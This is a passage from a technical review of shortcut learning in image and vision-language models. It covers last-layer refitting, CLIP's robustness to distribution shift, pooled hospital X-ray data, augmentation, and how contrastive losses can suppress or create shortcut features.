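The added patches raise another doubt. Before refitting, the network did equally well on malignant lesions with and without patches, so the patches were hardly misleading it. After refitting, it did much better on malignant lesions with patches than on those without. Only malignant images had digitally added patches, so the new layer may have used traces of the editing, which would be a new shortcut introduced by the balanced set.

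Le's group also mapped which parts of an image activated individual units. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A few responded to the lesion alone but to the patch when one was present, and refitting kept some of these. Mixed units can still be useful. If one unit computes lesion + patch and another computes lesion − patch, adding them cancels the patch. But if every unit that detects lesions stops responding to them when a patch is present, no choice of last-layer weights can recover the lesion information. The researchers caution that their activation maps may be inaccurate and that one dataset cannot settle the general question.

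Some evidence also supports the view. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, which found that features learned in ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO on several datasets.

### Correcting a network without group labels

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) freeze the trained network and look for counterexamples in its representations. They compute the average representation of each class and pick out the examples that are closer to another class's average, such as a duck closer to the landbird average. They then estimate what each class average would be if backgrounds were balanced, by giving these examples the same total weight as the rest of their class. Finally, they rescale the representation to bring examples closer to this estimated average and fit a new last layer.

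The procedure reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, although average accuracy fell by eight points. Since the network stayed frozen, the information behind these gains must already have been in its representations. The procedure assumes that the shortcut is strong enough to pull counterexamples towards the wrong class. It also learns the rescaling from validation data. In the Waterbirds validation set, half the birds are on the mismatched background, so the procedure had balanced images, though not their group labels.

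SAGE generates the balanced set instead. Luo and colleagues sort the training images of each class into clusters of similar pictures, on the assumption that images with the same background tend to fall together. They adapt an image generator to produce pictures from any chosen cluster, then use it twice. One batch, as large as the original training set, favours rare clusters and joins the training data. A much smaller batch covers the clusters evenly and serves to refit the last layer. Their experiments separate the two uses:

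| Change to ordinary training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Add generic generated images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Add images from rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Refit the last layer on a balanced generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Add images from rare clusters and refit | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs with different furniture and objects. On Waterbirds, adding 4,795 training images raised worst-group accuracy by 4 points, while refitting only the last layer on 468 images raised it by 15. This is some of the best evidence for reweighting over adding more data, but the refitting row shows the best of three set sizes, and half of the enlarged training set still consisted of the original images, with their correlation intact.

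On CelebA, the generated set did better than a balanced set of real images, which scored 62.8%. But Luo's group left out the repeated draws and the weight penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues had used both with real images and reached 88.3%.

### Making a network learn more features

Reweighting cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Diversity losses address this by training several networks, or several output layers, on the same data and rewarding them for being different. If one relies on the background, the loss encourages another to use the bird. Someone still has to choose the right one, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that one such method needs enough counterexamples in the validation data to make that choice.

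*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tests several losses of this kind. One trains networks to have low centred kernel alignment, a measure that computes how similar each network's representations are for every pair of examples, then compares those similarities between two networks. In image classification, a linear classifier fitted to the combined representations of such networks did substantially better on out-of-distribution data than one fitted to those of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters.

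Random differences between networks are hard to beat, however. Networks trained separately from different starting points outperformed a single larger network, and another of Yunis's methods, based on projected gradient descent, did not improve on them. In language modelling, none of the diversity losses clearly improved on random differences.

### Predictions about variety and comparison

If a network already learns the core features in ordinary training, one trained by comparison may do better only because its last layer weights them better. A fair test would be to refit the last layers of the comparison-trained network and the pooled one on the same balanced set. If the performance gap closes, comparison was an indirect way of reweighting the features, but if the gap remains, comparison has improved the representation.

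By the same reasoning, a few hundred examples in which the shortcut feature is independent of the label should give most of the benefit of a large varied dataset, provided that the network already has good features. Kirichenko and colleagues got 89.3% by fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-trained network on the balanced validation images alone, without the Waterbirds training set.

Varying the data and comparing examples should both matter most where refitting fails, which is when the core feature is hard to learn, the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label, and the network has not been pretrained. The task with cars and trucks under handwritten digits met all three conditions.

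## Does more varied data remove shortcuts in practice?

The best-known success for varied data is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. Training with a contrastive loss moves the representation of each image closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and picks the closest. CLIP's score drops by only about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set, compared with about 12 points for most networks trained on ImageNet.

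CLIP uses both proposed remedies, because its training images are more varied than ImageNet's and its loss compares examples. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate their effects in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, and concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the images.

### The same images with captions or labels

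Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted test sets as well, so a raw score can't show whether a model is unusually robust. Fang and colleagues therefore used a measure called effective robustness:

accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β is a curve, fitted to models trained on ImageNet, that gives the expected accuracy on the shifted data for a given accuracy on ImageNet. If such models typically score 63% on ImageNetV2 when they score 75% on ImageNet, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

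To compare training losses fairly, the researchers needed images that had both a class label and a natural caption. They traced 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images to Flickr and recovered their titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained the same image network with CLIP's contrastive loss on the captions and, separately, with an ordinary classification loss on the labels. On most of the shifted test sets, which included sketches and objects on random backgrounds, both kinds of model followed roughly the same curve relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted set. Neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. The best model trained on natural captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the one trained on labels. The result therefore depends on the curve being a fair way to compare models of different accuracy.

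They also ruled out other explanations. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network improved accuracy but not effective robustness, and changing the wording of the test phrases in more than a hundred ways made no real difference. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so dataset size alone does not explain the robustness.

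In another experiment, the researchers used YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% across the shifted tests. The alternative model first learned from the images alone, using a method called SimCLR. They then trained it to classify the 1.7 million images whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% and 18.8% on the same tests, and its effective robustness was similar to the CLIP model's.

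This shows that captions are not essential, but it is weaker evidence that comparison is unnecessary. Both YFCC models learned by comparing examples, because SimCLR also uses a contrastive loss, which trains the model to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly and other images differently. A contrastive loss is not enough by itself, since contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. It is still unclear whether ordinary classification would do as well on the YFCC images, because a classifier that Fang's group trained on them from scratch was too inaccurate to compare.

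Captions are also a poor way to remove a shortcut. One of the Flickr images shows a duck and has the tags "lake", "water" and "bird", so matching the image to its text rewards the network for detecting the lake as well as the duck. The experiment therefore doesn't test pairs chosen to vary the background.

CLIP's success also doesn't come mainly from having seen near-copies of the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed images highly similar to the test images from the training data, and the largest relative drop in accuracy was 11%, on the sketches.

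The training loss can matter for purposes other than reducing shortcuts. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on the same YFCC images and found that those trained with CLIP's loss predicted people's choices better than those trained with SimCLR's. However, the comparison measured similarity to people rather than reliance on shortcuts, and the captions gave CLIP extra information.

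### More web images

Researchers designed the shifted tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so the tests may miss the shortcuts in web data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal to test for these. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each of the 45 remaining animals, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

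Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard groups. The table shows how many points they lost, for a smaller and a larger image network:

| Training data | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| DataComp, 1 billion pairs, filtered | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs, filtered | 14.4 | 10.2 |

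Training on five times as many LAION pairs barely reduced the loss, even though the comparison favored the larger dataset, because the photographs were selected using a model trained on the smaller one. OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave better results than LAION's 2 billion. The filtered datasets did best, although the experiment does not show whether filtering weakened the link between animals and backgrounds or helped in some other way. Larger networks also did better. With the 2 billion LAION pairs, the loss was 20.0 points for the smaller network in the table and 10.6 for the largest network tested.

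Networks trained on ImageNet lost less than comparable CLIP models. One with the same design as the smaller network in the table lost 10.0 points. This does not show that training on ImageNet makes models more robust, because Wang and colleagues chose photographs on which a CLIP model performed poorly. A test built from an ImageNet model's mistakes would favour CLIP instead.

The background may not explain the whole loss either. A vulture in the sky is usually flying and one in a tree is perched, so the bird's shape changes along with the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the loss on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that isolates the animal from its background. For two of the models, this barely changed the gap, which stayed at around 10%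 for one and 6% for the other.

Waterbirds offers a cleaner test, because its creators pasted the birds onto the backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. CLIP had learned from web data the same reliance on backgrounds that Waterbirds was designed to produce. However, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading visual features than linear classifiers, with larger versions doing better.

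### A second hospital

Adding environments can introduce a shortcut, as happened when researchers pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested how often this happens. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia. For each label and each pair of hospitals, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on data from both. They tested each network on patients from both hospitals, divided into four groups by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and recorded its accuracy on the group where it did worst (worst-group accuracy).

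Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%. This is surprising because the test set included patients from that hospital, so the added images made the training data more like the test data. When the total number of training images was held constant, adding the second hospital lowered accuracy in 51% of settings. Some of the benefit of adding a hospital therefore came from having more images.

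To test whether a shortcut was responsible, the researchers divided the patients by whether a rule based only on hospital would classify them correctly. If pneumonia is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, the rule is right about ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, and wrong about the others. In 37 of the 47 harmed settings, accuracy rose where the rule was right and fell where it was wrong. This pattern fits a shortcut better than it fits the disease merely becoming rarer in the training data, which would tend to make the network answer "healthy" more often at both hospitals.

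This cue would be hard to avoid. A linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the representations of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from those networks' training data. A network trained to identify the hospital was right 73% of the time from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the scan, compared with 25% for guessing among the four hospitals. Because the signal is so widespread, cropping out a visible metal token would not remove it.

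Whether extra data helped also depended on the disease. It almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often hurt with pneumonia, even though the rates of both varied widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to detect, so identifying the hospital helps the network more.

They then equalised the disease rates by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower rate. This improved on the unbalanced data in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had hurt accuracy, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Where adding a hospital had helped, balancing lowered accuracy in 26 of 61 settings, probably because it discarded useful images.

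Balancing harmed performance less often when the researchers controlled for the amount of data, so independence and the amount of data both matter. The gains from balancing may also overstate the effect of removing the shortcut, because discarding healthy patients makes the disease more common in the training set. This can raise accuracy on ill patients whether or not the network uses the hospital as a shortcut.

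### Augmentation can replace one shortcut with another

Augmentation varies a feature, such as texture or colour, but the network may find another cue. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for cues in the frequencies of an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad shapes and high frequencies for fine detail. They removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose on each class. For each class, they kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and deleted the rest from every test image.

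If a network still recognises zebras from these few frequencies, they are enough to identify the class. If it also labels filtered pictures of other things as zebras, it is responding to the pattern without needing the animal. The researchers call this a frequency shortcut. The table gives the share of filtered images that received each label, first for images that belonged to the class and then for all others:

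| Network and training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| ResNet18 with AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
| ResNet18 with AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
| ResNet18 with stylised images | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |
| ResNet50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% |

AutoAugment and AugMix apply mixtures of changes to images, such as rotation and altered colour. AutoAugment weakened all three shortcuts, while AugMix weakened the one for zebras and strengthened the one for ships. Training on repainted images, which had made networks prefer shape to texture, almost eliminated the zebra and ship shortcuts but created a strong one for Siamese cats. The network now gave the cat label to more than half of the filtered images of other things. Since repainting removes texture, the network had apparently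 found a simple cue in the cats' shape. ResNet50, a larger network, relied less on the zebra pattern and more on the ship pattern.

The researchers also built an o.o.d. test from drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of related classes. Augmentation with stylised images still raised ResNet18's average score on it from 36.7% to 48.7%. They warn that some of the success may be an illusion, because a shortcut can also work on the new images. Their example of a failure is less convincing. They used horses to test whether a network had learned the shape of a zebra, but classifying a horse as something other than a zebra is not obviously a mistake.

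### SpuriVerse

The studies above deal with one kind of shortcut at a time. Yang and colleagues used SpuriVerse, their collection of misleading photographs, to test whether training a model against many shortcuts helps it avoid others it has not seen.

They began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of them wrongly. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors a misleading feature might explain, and it proposed 1,717. Human annotators accepted 194, and 124 of those passed the final check, which used generated images with and without the suspected feature. These 124 are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, but the procedure could miss any shortcut that GPT-4o did not recognise or that the image generator could not reproduce.

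In 37% of the cases, the model seems to have followed the most prominent object in the scene. In another 33%, it relied on objects that often appear together, as when it decided that someone walking with ski poles was skiing. The fifteen models scored between 15% and 38% on the original photographs, all below the 41% expected from guessing. Every model scored at least 30 points lower on the generated images with the misleading feature than on ordinary questions. For example, o3 scored 50% on those images and 85% on ordinary questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 37% and 79%. Generated images also differ from ordinary photographs in other ways, so the misleading feature may not account for the whole gap.

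Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its score on the original photographs from 16% to 42%. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score only to 25%.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang's group trained two open models on about 70% of the kinds of misleading feature and tested them on kinds they had not seen. Each test used roughly 25 original photographs, so the scores are noisy, but the main differences are large:

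| Images used for fine-tuning | Qwen, unseen kinds | Qwen, ordinary images | Llama, unseen kinds | Llama, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Misleading photographs | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated misleading images | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

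The ordinary images serve as a control. There were about as many of them as generated misleading images, but training on them gave little or no improvement on unseen kinds. The benefit of the misleading images therefore came from what they showed, and not just from extra training. The set of original photographs was about a tenth as large, which may explain why it helped less.

The researchers then replaced ordinary images with misleading ones in steps, adding more kinds of misleading image each time. Accuracy on unseen kinds rose, while accuracy on ordinary images fell. They take this as a sign that more diverse shortcuts improve generalisation. But the number of kinds increased together with the proportion of misleading images, so either could be responsible. Separating the two effects would require training sets with the same number of misleading images, drawn from a few kinds in one set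 and many in another.

Yang and colleagues interpret the drop in performance on ordinary images as evidence that the models need shortcuts to perform well. Fine-tuning may instead have taught the models a new shortcut. The prominent feature in the misleading images always suggests a wrong answer, so a model can lower its training loss by learning to reject the obvious answer. This rule would work on unseen kinds of misleading image but fail on ordinary ones. Adding ordinary images to the training data makes the rule less useful, which is consistent with the smaller drop in the last row. A better test of independence from shortcuts would train models on equal numbers of generated images with and without the misleading feature.

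The trade-off is worthwhile only if misleading images are common enough. Fine-tuning Qwen on generated misleading images raised its score by 43.2 points on unseen kinds of misleading images and lowered it by 14.0 points on ordinary images. If these changes held for a mix of the two, overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 24.5% of the questions used misleading images, since 14.0/(43.2 + 14.0) = 0.245. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, questions whether removing them is always a good strategy, because context such as a field of grass often helps in recognising a cow.

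### Tests from 2026

Newer vision-language models still make similar mistakes. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares ordinary images with altered ones that contradict what a model would normally predict. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the originals and 46.7% on the altered images, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. Showing a model both versions together helped in many cases but did not reliably stop it from defaulting to its usual predictions. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports similar failures on images with unusual combinations of objects, though it tested older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

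The misleading cue can also be text. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on abnormal images with false descriptions, and it answered 7.9% of the questions correctly. A strong instruction to ignore the text raised this to 57.3%. But the low score depended heavily on the wording. When GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions for 200 of the test cases and the images stayed the same, accuracy on those with false text was 68.0%.

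These models learned from far more data than the networks in the earlier experiments, so scale had not removed the problem by the time of GPT-5. Because the studies did not vary the training data, they cannot show what kind of data would have helped. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from 2025, and later models may do better.

### Which kind of variety helped

The experiments that changed the training data sort as follows:

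| What increased | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | LAION grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs | Almost the same loss on unusual backgrounds |
| Values of a feature | Augmentation changed colours and textures | Some shortcuts weakened and others appeared |
| Environments | X-rays came from two hospitals instead of one | Worst-group accuracy fell in 43% of settings |
| Independence of hospital and disease | The two hospitals had equal disease rates | Better than unbalanced data in 45 of 47 harmed settings |
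| Counterexamples | Fine-tuning used many kinds of misleading image | Large gains on unseen kinds, losses on ordinary images |
| Several of these at once | YFCC replaced ImageNet, or filtered web data replaced unfiltered | More robust models |

Variety is most likely to remove a shortcut when it makes the shortcut feature less informative about the label. Adding environments can instead make the feature more informative, as it did with the hospitals and with robot demonstrations in which each task had its own camera viewpoint. Making the feature independent of the label isn't enough for good performance, because the network also needs enough examples to learn the disease. In 14 of the 47 harmed settings, performance was no better with two balanced hospitals than with one.

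CLIP's success is harder to classify. Photographs taken by many people may show the same object in more settings, which would weaken the link between object and background, but Fang and colleagues did not measure this. If this explains CLIP's success, web data happens to break some shortcuts but leaves others in place, such as the one between waterbirds and water.

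## Does a contrastive loss avoid shortcuts by itself?

CLIP compares each photograph with many captions during training, yet it still recognises waterbirds better on water than on land. Comparing examples did not remove this shortcut, and CLIP's robustness probably comes from its varied images. A contrastive loss does not specify which features the network should use to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, so the features it uses depend largely on the pairs.

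### The InfoNCE loss

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a representation. InfoNCE, the most widely used contrastive loss, compares an anchor with one positive, which should match it, and several negatives, which should not:

L = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the representations of the anchor and the positive, sᵢ is the similarity between the anchor and negative i, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Every representation has length 1, so similarities run from −1 to 1. We can read the fraction as the probability of picking the positive out of the whole set.

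Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a duck on a lake, the positive is another crop of the same photograph, and the two negatives show a sparrow on a lawn and an owl in a tree. One encoder records only the background, so two images have similarity 1 if their backgrounds match and 0 if they differ. With τ = 0.5, its loss is

−ln [ e² / (e² + 1 + 1) ] = −ln (7.39 / 9.39) = 0.24.

An encoder that records only the kind of bird produces the same three similarities and therefore the same loss, so training on these pairs does not favor encoding the bird.

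Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved a general version of this. They treat an image as the product of several independent features, such as colour and shape. An encoder suppresses a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. It distinguishes a feature if images with different values never share a representation. Their first proposition is that, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, for any feature there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss.

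The proof constructs the two encoders. In the limit, the loss splits into two terms. One is lowest when two views of the same image have identical representations, and the other when the representations of all images are spread evenly over the available space. For example, the images could be pictures of arrows with random hues and directions, and the encoder could output a point on a circle. An encoder that places each picture by its hue, and so suppresses direction, minimises both terms, because the two views share a hue and the hues are spread evenly. An encoder that places each picture by the arrow's direction also minimises both terms.

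The proposition assumes that each feature varies evenly over a continuous range, so that any one feature is enough to identify an image. It also shows only that solutions that suppress features exist, not how often training finds them. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) offers a different explanation, that training can get stuck at these solutions because the loss there is already very close to the minimum.

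### Lower loss, worse shape and texture

Robinson's group trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images that combine ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They used SimCLR, which treats two altered copies of an image as a positive pair. They then froze each encoder and fitted a linear classifier to its representations to predict each feature. For encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss, the classifiers made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture.

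The same conflict appeared in STL-digits, where copies of a handwritten digit cover parts of a photograph of an object. Across seven encoders, a lower loss correlated with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects. When the negatives were too easy to tell apart, training made the objects harder to recognize from the representation than before training.

These correlations are across encoders trained with different temperatures and negatives. To make the losses comparable, the researchers computed them all at a temperature of 0.5, which put encoders trained on harder comparisons at a disadvantage. The result shows that the loss is a poor guide to the quality of a representation, but it doesn't show that lowering the loss further in a single training run would erase shape. The researchers also left out SimCLR's usual random colour changes on Trifeature, so colour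 remained available as a cue.

### Harder pairs trade one feature for another

If an encoder can distinguish easy negatives by colour alone, harder negatives might force it to learn shape. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by sampling negatives that resembled the anchor and by lowering the temperature τ, which gives similar negatives more influence. A negative with similarity 0.9 counts e^(0.9/τ) times as much as one with similarity 0, which is about 6 times at τ = 0.5 and 66 million times at τ = 0.05.

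Both changes improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. The paper's second proposition explains why. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives in every comparison have the same shape, shape cannot help to pick out the positive. To minimise the loss, the encoder has to spread the images of circles and the images of squares separately, each evenly over the whole space. The two distributions are then identical, so the encoder has suppressed shape.

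Hard negatives resemble the anchor in the features that the encoder already uses. Concentrating training on them therefore pushes the encoder to learn new features, but no longer pushes it to keep the old ones. This is useful if the old features are shortcuts and harmful if they are core features.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson's group designed implicit feature modification (IFM) to avoid this trade-off. During training, IFM moves the positive's representation away from the anchor's and moves the negatives' representations towards the anchor's, each by a distance ε. These are the small changes that raise the loss most. In the formula, this means subtracting ε from s⁺ and adding ε to every sᵢ. The network then trains on the average of the original and modified losses.

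Setting ε = 0.1 changes the similarities in the duck example from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and raises the loss from 0.24 to 0.34. The increase is the same whether the encoder records the background or the bird, so IFM does not favour the core feature. IFM is meant to make the loss harder to lower with the features a network already uses, so that the network has to learn others as well.

On Trifeature, IFM improved the representation of all three features at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved the representation of the objects only slightly and did not harm that of the digits. Gains on ordinary image classification were small. With MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, IFM at its best settings raised accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 81.1% on ImageNet100. For lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing rose from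 0.566 to 0.615, though several other outcomes barely changed. None of these classification or medical tests breaks a known shortcut, so the results show somewhat better features but not whether the models rely less on shortcuts.

### Anything two views share can become a shortcut

A contrastive loss can create a shortcut that would not exist in ordinary training, where a cue is useful only if it helps to predict the label. In SimCLR, a cue is useful if the two views of an image share it and other images lack it.

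Chen, Luo and Li (2020) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that a network trained with a contrastive loss can learn a shortcut. They placed copies of a handwritten digit over ImageNet photographs. Adding more distinct digits to the training set barely affected a network trained on the ImageNet labels. When the network was trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, adding more distinct digits made them easier to identify from the representation and sharply reduced accuracy on the photographs. Both views of a photograph carried the same digit, so the network could easily match the views by matching the digits.

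A large object can suppress a smaller one in the same way. The researchers placed two digits on a canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier could identify the small digit from the representation:

| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
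| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit, since an untrained network scored about 16.5%. With digits of equal size, SimCLR still reached about 99% when it trained on eight at once, so having several objects in an image was not enough to cause this failure.

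In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues added a random code to each image and kept it identical in both views. A few bits were enough to ruin the representation of the image, whichever contrastive loss or batch size they tried. The likely reason is that matching the code alone rules out nearly all the negatives. Ten bits allow 1,024 codes, so in a batch of 1,024 images only about one other image has the same code as the anchor. Each additional bit doubles the number of codes, so the batch would have to double to keep as many negatives with the anchor's code.

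The extra bits did much less damage to a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input. Reconstructing an image requires information about the rest of its content, even when the extra bits are enough to identify it. The choice of contrastive method can also matter. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports severe feature suppression with SimCLR and a milder form with MoCo-v2, although MoCo's memory mechanism had not solved the problem with random codes.

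Chen et al. conclude that contrastive methods rely on augmentation to remove easy cues. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone. SimCLR normally prevents this by changing the colours of each view at random, and its representations are much worse without this step. Someone has to know which cue to vary, as with data augmentation in ordinary training.

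### Numbered images and captions

The same thing can happen when the two views are an image and its caption. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, gave each image a unique number, drew its digits on the picture and added them to the end of all its captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on these data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. When the test images and captions also had matching numbers, both models paired them perfectly. The table shows how often each model's first choice of caption was correct when the test data had no numbers:

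| Training data and method | CLIP, Flickr30k | CLIP, COCO | VSE++, Flickr30k | VSE++, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 86.9% | 63.8% | 52.6% | 42.2% |
| Numbers | 57.2% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Numbers, with reconstruction | 64.0% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 3.9% |
| Numbers, with IFM | 73.8% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the damage came from the models being able to match numbers between the two. VSE++ had learned only to match the numbers. CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had suppressed features CLIP already had.

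IFM helped CLIP but not VSE++, perhaps because CLIP had other features to use. The reconstruction method adds a loss that requires the caption's representation to predict a separate language model's representation of the same caption. It helped both models, but it works by preserving information about single captions rather than by comparing examples.

Bleeker and colleagues also state a theorem that contrastive training with several captions per image never captures everything the captions describe. They assume that training discards whatever a given caption leaves out, but the loss does not require this. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence, though the unique number they put on every image is a much more reliable cue than most real datasets contain.

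### Hard negative captions

Real captions allow a subtler shortcut, which is to ignore word order. To match a picture of a horse eating grass with its caption, a model seldom needs to know which one is eating the other, because few other captions mention both. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this by shuffling the words in the captions of two standard test sets. Most models still matched images with captions almost as well as before. The researchers argue that contrastive training on ordinary captions gives a model little reason to learn word order. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) develops a theory of why swapped, replaced or added words can fool CLIP's text encoder.

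Yuksekgonul's group proposed training on hard negatives. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and added a false caption for each image by swapping words or phrases in the true one. They also put similar images in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, did much better on the group's own benchmark, ARO:

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations ("the horse is eating the grass") | 50% | 63% | 81% |
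| Attributes ("the crouched cat and the open door") | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

The original CLIP is the baseline here, so these gains include any benefit from further training on COCO.

A more serious problem is that the test itself contains a shortcut, because a caption like "The grass is eating the horse" is obviously wrong without the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from several such benchmarks to two models that never saw the images. One rated how plausible each sentence was and the other checked its grammar. These text-only models did best on nine of ten tasks, in a comparison that included 17 versions of CLIP.

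NegCLIP's training has the same weakness. Its hard negatives, which are captions with words swapped, were meant to remove one shortcut but introduced another. A swapped caption never matches any image in the batch, so a network can learn to reject it from its odd wording alone.

Hsieh's group built a new benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, to remove this cue. ChatGPT wrote fluent false captions, and people discarded any that were still true of the image. The researchers then discarded more examples until the false caption got the higher plausibility and grammar scores about as often as the true one, which left 7,512 examples. They concluded that earlier tests had "hugely overestimated" the gains from hard negatives.

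### Evidence on hard negatives from 2025 and 2026

Some of the gain survives on the better test. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several models on SugarCrepe and two other benchmarks:

| Model | SugarCrepe | BiVLC | BISCOR-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.0 | 36.8 | 1.4 |
| NegCLIP | 83.6 | 44.9 | 1.8 |
| TripletCLIP | 82.6 | 35.2 | 1.2 |
| Frozen CLIP with added alignment, COCO | 80.9 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
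| Frozen CLIP with added alignment, generated hard negatives | 86.3 | 61.3 | 13.2 |

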